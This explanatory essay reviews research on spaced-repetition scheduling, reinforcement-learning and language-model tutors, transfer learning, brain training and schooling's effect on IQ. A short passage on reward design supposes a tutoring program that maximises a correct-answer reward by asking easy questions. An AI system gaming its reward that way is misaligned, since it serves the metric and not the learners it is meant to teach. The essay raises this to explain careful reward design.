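With a half-life of 3 days, a student has a 50 percent chance of remembering a word after 3 days and a 25 percent chance after 6. Suppose the program schedules a review when this probability falls to 80 percent, which takes 0.32 half-lives, and each successful review doubles the half-life:

| Review | Half-life before it (days) | Wait (days) | Day of review |
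|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 7.7 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 48 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

After five reviews in a month, the half-life is 96 days and the sixth review can wait another month. If the student instead forgets the word at the third review, and this halves the half-life to 6 days, the next review comes 1.9 days later. Sebastian Leitner recommended a rougher version of this method in the 1970s, long before people had apps for it. Students sort flashcards into boxes, review each box less often than the one before, and return forgotten cards to the first box.

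The 80 percent threshold was arbitrary. Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, replaced it with a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest cost. Their program controls u, the rate of reviewing. At every moment, the student pays for poor recall and for time spent on reviews:

cost = ½(1 − m)² + ½qu²

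Here m is the probability of recall, and q sets how costly reviews are. Let J(m, n) be the lowest expected future cost when the probability of recall is m and the forgetting rate is n, which is 0.69 divided by the half-life. A review resets m to 1. If the student remembers, n falls to (1 − a)n, and if not, it rises to (1 + b)n. The best rate of reviewing balances the cost of a little more reviewing against the expected saving:

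q × u = J(m, n) − m × J(1, (1 − a)n) − (1 − m) × J(1, (1 + b)n)

The solution turns out to be simple:

u = (1 − m)/√q

With q = 1 and time in days, the program schedules reviews at a rate of one every five days for a word with an 80 percent chance of recall, and one every two days for a word with a 50 percent chance. It draws the exact review time at random from this rate, which rises as the chance of recall, m, falls. Difficult words need no separate rule because m falls faster for them.

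The schedule is optimal only for a student who forgets as the model assumes, and nobody forgets exactly that way. The model assumes that each successful review multiplies a memory's half-life by the same factor, however soon it follows the last review. If every success doubled the half-life, ten successful reviews in ten minutes would raise it from 3 days to more than 8 years. Tabibian and colleagues knew that cramming doesn't work like this, but they kept the assumption partly because the mathematics would otherwise be very difficult, and partly because relaxing it did not improve predictions on their data.

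The numbers in the model come from records of past reviews. Tabibian and colleagues used two weeks of data from the language-learning app Duolingo, covering about 12 million study sessions, to estimate an initial forgetting rate for each word and the typical effects of success and failure. FSRS, a scheduler included in the flashcard program Anki since 2023, fits about 20 parameters to a person's own review history. It predicts the chance of recall before each past review and uses gradient descent to reduce the same kind of loss used to train language models. It also assumes that a successful review strengthens a memory more when the person had nearly forgotten it, which avoids the absurd result for cramming.

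### What better scheduling has achieved

Tabibian and colleagues tested their algorithm by finding Duolingo users who happened to review words at roughly the times it would have chosen, rather than by assigning anyone to its schedule. There were such users because people often ignored Duolingo's recommended times. Words reviewed on roughly the algorithm's schedule had lower forgetting rates than words reviewed at a constant rate or whenever recall fell to a threshold. But people who review at good times may also differ in other ways, such as how regularly they study.

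Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues later ran a randomised trial with about 50,700 people in Germany who were using an app to prepare for the written driving test (*Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize*, 2021). The learners decided when to study, and the app chose the questions. For one group, a related algorithm favoured questions the learner was most likely to have forgotten. Another group got easier questions first, and a third got random ones.

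Forgetting rates were typically 48 percent lower with the algorithm than with random questions, and 40 percent lower than with easier questions first. These reductions correspond to memory half-lives 92 and 67 percent longer. Upadhyay and colleagues summarise the benefit as remembering the material about 69 percent longer.

The trial is less conclusive than its size suggests. The analysis excluded 32,445 people who had used the app for less than two days, since no schedule helps someone who is cramming. After this and other exclusions, 1,564 of the 10,151 learners in the algorithm's group remained. People in that group were also more likely to quit during the first two days, so those who remained may have been unusually committed. Neither alternative was designed to repeat questions at sensible times, so the trial doesn't show how much the algorithm improves on Leitner's boxes.

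Schedulers also have to consider how long each review takes. Earlier simulations had suggested waiting until recall fell to 40 percent, because a difficult retrieval strengthens memory more. Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, objected that failed retrievals take more time. Suppose a correct answer takes 2 seconds and a wrong one takes 8, including 4 of feedback. A student who gets 94 percent right can then answer about 560 questions in 22 minutes, compared with about 240 for one who gets 40 percent right.

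Eglington and Pavlik simulated students learning Japanese vocabulary for 22 minutes and taking a test three days later. The best policy was to practise whichever word was closest to a 94 percent chance of recall without exceeding it. Policies with thresholds of 80 percent or more improved memory by 39 to 55 percent over the best conventional schedule. In an experiment with people, optimal scheduling increased the number of words recalled by up to 40 percent. This advice suits flashcards, where right answers are quick, but it might not suit geometry, where a student can spend ten minutes on a correct proof.

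### Letting a program discover the lesson plan

A more ambitious approach uses reinforcement learning to find the whole sequence of lessons. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early system from the 2000s. The program's state was a list of what the student had learned, its actions were the possible next lessons, and it received a reward only when the student had learned everything. By trying different sequences, it could learn which lesson to give next in each state.

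The idea is older than modern machine learning. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a mathematical model of memory to choose which German words students should practise. A week later, they remembered about twice as many as students who had practised words chosen at random.

In their 2019 review *Where's the Reward?*, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill traced this research back to the 1960s. *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023) reports the review's finding that more than half of the teaching policies tested on students beat every alternative they were compared with. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and some of the alternatives were weak. The review also found that reinforcement learning worked best when psychological theory limited what the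 program could do. A 2021 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, still described practical improvements as something that future work might bring.

Theory helps because there are too few students for a program to learn to teach by trial and error alone. A program can play millions of games against itself, but it can't give a million students poor lessons while it learns. *RLTutor* (2021) therefore trains its teaching program on a simulated student, whose parameters come from a real student's study history, so that the program needs fewer real lessons.

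Recent systems also use theories of learning to design the reward. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a program that decides when students may use an AI assistant. The program receives a large reward when the student completes a task and a small penalty for time. Other parts of the reward draw on theories about how students monitor their own thinking, how much information they can handle at once, and when it helps to struggle before getting an answer. The tutor in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) receives a reward for balancing new material against retention of old material.

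These choices matter because a program is built to maximise the reward it is given. If the reward were the number of correct answers, the program could maximise it by asking easy questions. A test six months later would be closer to what teachers want, but a single score after hundreds of decisions would give little indication of which lessons had helped.

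## Trials of language models as tutors

Tutoring by language models is the most widely tested way of giving each person individual material and feedback. Unlike flashcard software, which can only choose the next card, a language model can also comment on the line where a student's working went wrong. Most of the randomised trials date from 2025 and 2026, and their results range from clear gains to an apparent loss.

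### What the tutor does at each turn

Each time a student sends a message, the tutoring software gives the model a block of text containing standing instructions (such as not to reveal the answer), the exercise or course notes, and the conversation so far. The model can adapt its reply to the student only through this text, so unless the software saves notes on the student, the next conversation starts with no information about them.

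Many of these tutors are general-purpose models that get their teaching method only from their instructions. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 AI tutors the same two prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for the conversation. LearnLM is an exception because Google fine-tuned it for teaching. Guided Learning, a mode in Google's Gemini app, builds on this work (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). On the practice site Khan Academy, older software can choose the exercises instead of the language model, using a student's test scores, which is a cruder method than knowledge tracing.

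### Performance with the tool and ability without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students did mathematics practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version given instructions designed to protect learning, or without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, grades during practice were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the version designed to protect learning.

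On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who never had access. The guarded group did about as well as the group without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The guarded group's grades had more than doubled during practice, with no measurable gain in what the students could do alone. A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both tools successful.

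A quarter of an hour of help from an AI can affect how well people solve problems without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems online, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, and it disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the others.

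The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways. The AI users had missed some practice, though 15 minutes was too short for them to forget how to do fractions. Some may have lost patience when the help was removed, since they earned nothing extra for correct answers.

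In a small randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who wrote the code by hand. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period but is observational. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI use correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern correlated with better performance without AI. The strongest programmers may use AI to add to their practice, while others may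 use it to avoid practising. But the competitions select people who have learned well, so we can't tell whether AI helped them.

### Trials in schools and universities

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, though their teachers had received the same training.

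Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test from an outside company, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials, lists a panel of 1,423 students with complete test data. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, but students there often learn little in a year. The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets and computers, the work in pairs and the new lesson structure.

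A much longer trial found a smaller benefit. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. They randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other practice software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, or 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year.

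Khan Academy without AI appears to produce similar gains per hour, so Khanmigo may have contributed little. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all students' messages, 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote.

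Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 students in the same district one practice program, with or without an AI tutor, to isolate the AI's contribution (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*). Students with the tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these students, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on material from the first exercise a week later, but the difference was only marginally significant. They had no advantage on the corresponding material they hadn't practised.

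In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors gave their classes a GPT-4o assistant that could consult the course materials. Final grades in those classes were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course, and 0.29 lower when the comparison included similar courses. Recorded participation in online coursework also fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

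But only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. If the whole 0.29 loss came from those students, they would have lost an average of about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student to the 3rd percentile. An effect that large is hard to believe, because many of them opened the tool only once. Access might instead have lowered grades by changing how instructors taught or by encouraging students to use other AI. Chance differences between instructors could also plausibly explain the loss, since each group had only 15. The low usage is good evidence that students won't necessarily use a chatbot added to their course, but the trial provides only weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

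Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or one term later. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays with simulated clients or organisations. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations with students weighted equally and by 0.26 with classes weighted equally.

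This trial provides the best evidence that AI can improve what university students can do without it, although the confidence intervals are wide. The main analysis of learning had only 44 class-terms from the experimental period, partly because the researchers excluded classes that had changed their instructor, curriculum or exams. The trial was also too small to show which tools worked.

### Why the results differ

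| Trial | Who directed the use | Amount of use | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Teachers, during lessons | About 15 hours in eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors, who designed the tools | Varied between courses | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students, during required practice | On a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Mostly students | 15 percent used it at all | −0.29 to −0.37 |

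The larger gains came when teachers built the AI into their lessons. This may be because students are bad at asking for help, especially when they don't know what they have misunderstood. Left to themselves, they may hardly use a tutor. In one programme that LA School Report describes, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to complete. But the trials in the table also differed in country, age, subject and control group, so the pattern doesn't prove that the teachers' direction caused the gains.

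Comparing students by how much they used a tutor can also mislead. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students with access to an AI practice site called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who solved fewer. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to do more problems, and motivated students might have done better anyway.

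Whether the tutor gives answers also matters. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of the same model and found that withholding answers prevented most of the harm but didn't produce a gain. Khanmigo also withholds answers, and most students ignored it. In Sierra Leone, Gemini also rarely gave direct solutions (2.1 percent of its messages), but teachers there had given students a task and a partner. A tutor that withholds answers seems to help only if students have some reason to do the work themselves.

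A more capable model isn't necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between model versions, although GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on reasoning tests. Those models are old, but the latest model isn't needed to explain a topic like fractions.

### Comparison with human tutors

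In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with personal tutors scored two standard deviations higher than those taught in ordinary classes, which would put the average tutored student ahead of 98 percent of students in ordinary classes. This "two sigma" figure, which people who promote AI tutoring often cite, is a poor guide to what tutoring usually achieves. It came from short experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, which tested students on narrow topics they had just studied. The tutored students also had to reach a higher mark before moving on, and they got feedback and correction that the ordinary classes didn't.

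Human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in randomised trials, according to Oreopoulos and Low. The larger gains in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities are close to this. Effects are usually bigger when students are tested immediately and only on the lesson. For example, Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that Harvard physics students, tested straight after the lesson, learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from an active-learning class.

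StudentBench allows a fairer comparison because everyone took the same kind of test. It analysed results from 2,383 people who answered questions modelled on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos before taking another test.

The AI groups gained 6.15 percentage points more than the video group, or about two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than the people with human tutors, which the researchers counted as equivalent because the uncertainty stayed within a margin of about 4.1 points. AI tutoring could still be as much as 2.2 points worse, about a third of its benefit over video, and the researchers couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor used about 7 cents of computation per session, while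 a human tutor charges around $75 an hour.

Northcutt and colleagues present this as a possible first step towards "recursive human self-improvement", in which AI makes people more capable, and more capable people use and develop AI better, which makes them more capable still. They tested only whether an hour of tutoring improves exam scores. Nobody in the study used the improvement to learn faster the next time, and the final test can't show whether the improvement lasted a day.

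### Learning to work with AI

Researchers studying people who use AI at work have given even less attention to whether those people learn. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is too pessimistic because most of the studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct.

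Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty interval included zero. A doctor who reads an AI's reasons for a diagnosis but never finds out whether the patient had the disease can't learn which reasons to believe.

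None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Those experiments would also need to test people without AI, because someone can learn when to accept a machine's diagnosis without getting better at diagnosing.

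## Whether training in one skill raises general ability

A good tutor can help people learn algebra or contract law faster, but the LessWrong commenter expects training to raise whatever IQ tests measure, which would also help people with subjects they had never studied. This can happen only if learning one thing makes people better at very different things.

Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the one practised near transfer, and improvement on dissimilar tasks far transfer. For example, practice at remembering digits can count as near transfer if it improves memory for letters, and as far transfer if it also improves performance on reasoning puzzles. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, but the benefit usually shrinks as tasks become less similar to the one practised.

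### General ability and IQ

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, called g. In the simplest version, with scores in standard deviations:

score on a test = a × g + s

Here a is the test's loading, which shows how closely the score follows g, and s is everything else that affects the score, including skills that only this test requires. Suppose a pattern-reasoning test has a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.6. The correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If training raised g by half a standard deviation, the two scores would rise by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. If training only taught people new words, their vocabulary scores would rise and their pattern scores would stay the same.

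An IQ score combines the results of several tests on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person's IQ can rise without any change in g if they learn skills that some of the tests require.

### Language models trained only on mathematics

Transfer is easier to study in language models, because researchers can control exactly what a model practises. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitating step-by-step solutions written by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

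| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

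Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also made it better at programming, which was not part of this training, while imitation made it worse at programming and at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 publicly available models. In most of them, gains in mathematics had not carried over to other areas, and the training method predicted whether they would better than the model's size or design did.

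Some of the extreme scores probably reflect the form of the answers. The planning test has yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing should score above 10.7 percent. The untrained model may often have failed to answer in a form the grader could recognise, and practice at finishing mathematics problems would help to fix that. The 2.3 percent score for spotting false statements is also far below what guessing would give.

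This affects the researchers' measure of transfer, which compares relative gains:

transfer = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics tests

An increase from 10.7 to 65.4 percent is a relative gain of 511 percent, compared with 37 percent for programming. Across the four tests of other kinds of reasoning, reinforcement learning has a transfer score of about 80, but this falls to about 15 without the planning test. The score for imitation falls to about zero without that test. So reinforcement learning on mathematics produced some far transfer, but much less than the overall score suggests.

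Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and word choice more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "but" and "so". This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, which strengthens abilities it already has, while imitation also pushes it towards another model's way of writing.

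The result is only a weak guide to human learning, where the closest comparison is between solving problems and copying out solutions. As in the s1 experiment, the practice may mainly have activated abilities gained in pretraining. The harm from imitation also has no obvious human counterpart, since a month of studying mathematics doesn't make people forget how to follow instructions.

### Brain training and its control groups

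N-back, the LessWrong commenter's example of training, became famous because of an experiment that Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues published in 2008. They used a version called dual n-back, in which people had to remember squares on a screen and spoken letters at the same time, and had to remember further back as they improved. About half of the 70 young adults in the experiment practised for around 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. Their scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose more than the other participants' scores did, and those who trained longest gained most.

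The comparison group took the tests twice and did nothing in between. The trained people knew they were in training and may have tried harder the second time. In 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tested whether expectations could affect scores by recruiting some students with a flyer that promoted the benefits of brain training and others with a flyer that didn't mention them. After an hour of the same n-back training, scores on reasoning tests rose by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points in the first group and did not rise in the second. The students chose which flyer to answer, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the training itself can't explain the difference.

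An active control group spends the same time on another activity that seems just as promising. Suppose trained people improve by 0.4 standard deviations on a reasoning test, half because they have seen similar questions before and half because they expect to improve. People who only take the tests would improve by 0.2, so the training would appear to add 0.2. An active control group would also improve by 0.4, and the apparent benefit would disappear. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* explains that a different task that gets harder as people improve matches motivation better, while an easy version of the trained task keeps the materials the same.

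In 2013, Thomas Redick and colleagues tested dual n-back training, using a visual search task as the active control. After 20 sessions, the people trained on dual n-back were much better at it but had gained no more on intelligence tests than the control groups. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from experiments on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. The training improved performance on other working-memory tasks, but comparisons with active control groups showed no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

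Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) found that the apparent benefits of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training for children were all smaller in better-designed experiments. Their later review, *Cognitive Training* (2022), found that working-memory training, video games and music produced close to zero far transfer (improvement in skills unlike the one trained) when the control group did a different activity instead of nothing. There were too few such experiments on chess for a firm conclusion, but those few also suggested no far transfer.

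The evidence on control groups isn't unanimous. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which active and passive controls gave similar results overall. But it also cites a meta-analysis of n-back training alone, which found noteworthy transfer only to other versions of n-back.

Practising reasoning may not raise general ability either. In *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training*, a study of 97 older adults, some people trained on logic and planning and others on working memory. Compared with people who did no training, both groups improved only on the tasks they had practised.

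*Extended Long‐Term Effects of Cognitive and Aerobic Training on Cognitive Function* reports a more encouraging result from following patients with stress-related exhaustion for four and a half years. Patients who had done cognitive training scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the control group on a combined measure and 0.68 higher on memory for events. But the 0.15 difference in reasoning was not significant, and the patients may have been recovering abilities they had lost.

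### Brain training and dementia

ACTIVE, the largest American trial of cognitive training in older adults, enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of about an hour. In the speed training, people identified an object in the middle of a screen while noticing another near the edge, and the program showed the objects for less and less time.

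The training improved the skills it targeted. Immediately afterwards, 87 percent of the speed group, 74 percent of the reasoning group and 26 percent of the memory group had reliably improved at what they had practised. The gains in speed and reasoning were still detectable ten years later.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used insurance records to find which of 2,021 participants were later diagnosed with dementia. The hazard ratio in the table is a group's rate of new diagnoses divided by the untrained group's rate. The extra sessions took place about one and three years after the original course.

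| Group | Received a diagnosis | Hazard ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 1 | |
| Memory | 44.8% | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.02 |
| Reasoning | 44.4% | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Speed | 43.6% | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Speed, with extra sessions | 39.8% | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Speed, without extra sessions | 45.8% | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.27 |

News reports focused on the 25 percent reduction in the group with extra speed sessions. Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* that none of the three training groups, taken as a whole, differed significantly from the untrained group. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could get extra ones, so the group with extra sessions may have excluded people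 in poor health, while the untrained group included them. The researchers also compared six subgroups without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

The researchers chose at random which eligible people got extra sessions, which allows a fairer comparison. Within the speed group, people who got the extra sessions had a hazard ratio of 0.81 relative to those who didn't, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.00. This is borderline evidence of a benefit. If the benefit is real, at most ten hours of extra practice lowered the risk for two decades, although the original course alone had no apparent effect. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

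Even a real reduction in dementia wouldn't show that the training had made anyone more intelligent. A treatment can slow decline without raising the ability people start with. The result was also based on diagnoses in medical records, not performance on unfamiliar problems. Reasoning training, which was closest to what IQ tests measure, did not significantly reduce diagnoses, with or without extra sessions.

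### How much a year of school adds

Schooling provides much better evidence that training can raise IQ. People with more education score higher on average, but this is partly because children with higher scores stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that try to separate that from the effect of schooling itself, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people.

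| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar scores in childhood who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 | 63 |
| People before and after a law raised the leaving age | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The first comparison may overstate the effect of education. Suppose two children both score 110 at age 10, and only one goes to university. That child was probably more able, because childhood tests are imprecise and universities select people using later evidence. Part of the difference between them in middle age would then have existed before university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed one of the datasets to correct for errors in both the childhood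 and the adult tests, and estimated an effect of 0.4 points per year of higher education.

Changes in the law provide more convincing evidence, because they make some people stay in school regardless of ability. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared young men's scores on their military examinations and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. Across all the studies of such laws, the benefit was no smaller among people tested in old age. But these laws mainly affect pupils who would otherwise have left early, so we can't assume that a fifth year of university would help as much.

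The comparison of birth dates gives the largest gain, but it covers only schoolchildren. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material taught in school (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

### Whether schooling raises g

Higher scores could mean that schooling raises g or that it teaches many specific skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these explanations using data from 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took ten different tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the later scores only through g. In the second, it also affected two specific tests directly. In the third, it affected only specific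 tests.

The last model fitted best. Education was directly linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for short stories. An earlier study of the same people had found no link between education and reaction time after accounting for childhood IQ. But this was one group of older people who were not randomly assigned to more schooling, and one model's better fit is indirect evidence about what happened in their brains.

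Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found broader gains in 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. They used the cut-off for starting school to separate the effect of a year of school from the effect of getting older. A year of school raised scores for acquired knowledge by 0.22 standard deviations, and scores for fluid intelligence and working memory by 0.14 each. A combined score for general intelligence (g) rose by about as much as fluid intelligence.

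This shows that schooling improves more than vocabulary, but not that it raises g itself. Researchers calculate a g score by weighting and adding scores on the individual tests, so it goes up when enough specific skills improve, whether or not g itself has changed. The Scottish study compared a model in which schooling affects only specific skills with one in which it affects g, but Judd and colleagues didn't. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't settle the question either, because most of the studies they combined had examined separate tests.

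### Whether people can learn most of what IQ tests measure

The LessWrong commenter is right that people can learn part of what IQ tests measure. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Better schooling was probably one of several causes.

But the evidence doesn't support "most" if it means that an average person could learn to match the highest scorers. An increase from 100 to 145 is three standard deviations. At 2.1 points per extra year of school, that increase would take about 21 years, even if every year helped as much as the first. At the 0.4 points a year that Eriksson and colleagues estimated for higher education, it would take more than a century. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains keep adding up, and expected them to level off.

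Schooling also doesn't seem to remove the differences between people. Judd and colleagues found no sign that its benefit depended on family income and education or on genetic variants associated with cognitive performance. Everyone in a class may improve while their ranking stays much the same. Ordinary teaching apparently doesn't help low scorers catch up, though another training method might.

### Whether past training was too crude

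Supporters of the proposal can reply that nobody has tried good enough training. Jaeggi's longest-trained group practised for about 8 hours, and people in ACTIVE for at most 22.5, all on a narrow set of exercises. Language models became capable in many areas by training on a vast range of text, and nobody would expect a memory game to have the same effect on them. A school year is broader, takes close to a thousand hours, and raises scores. *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (Bird Concept and Raemon, 2023) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as saying the research shows that little transfer happens, not that it can't.

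Richard Herrnstein and colleagues published a trial in 1986 that gives the reply some support. According to *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review on LessWrong, 895 Venezuelan pupils with an average age of 13 took either a year-long course in decision-making, four days a week, or a control course. The first group gained more on three tests of general ability, by 0.11, 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations, or about 2 to 6 IQ points. The smallest gain was on the Cattell test, which is meant to depend as little as possible on language and schooling, so the course may mostly have taught skills closer to those taught in ordinary lessons.

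People often fail to use what they know until someone tells them it is relevant. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then asked the students how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Only about 30 percent thought of aiming weak rays from several directions, but about 75 percent did so after a hint that the story might help. Training people to look for such connections might produce more transfer than training their memory.

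Better feedback alone probably won't be enough, however. Callaway and colleagues' planning tutor could calculate the value of every click, yet most of its benefit disappeared when people planned a road trip instead. If supporters blame every failure on training that is still too crude, no result could count against their view. They would have to decide in advance how much training is enough and what it should include.

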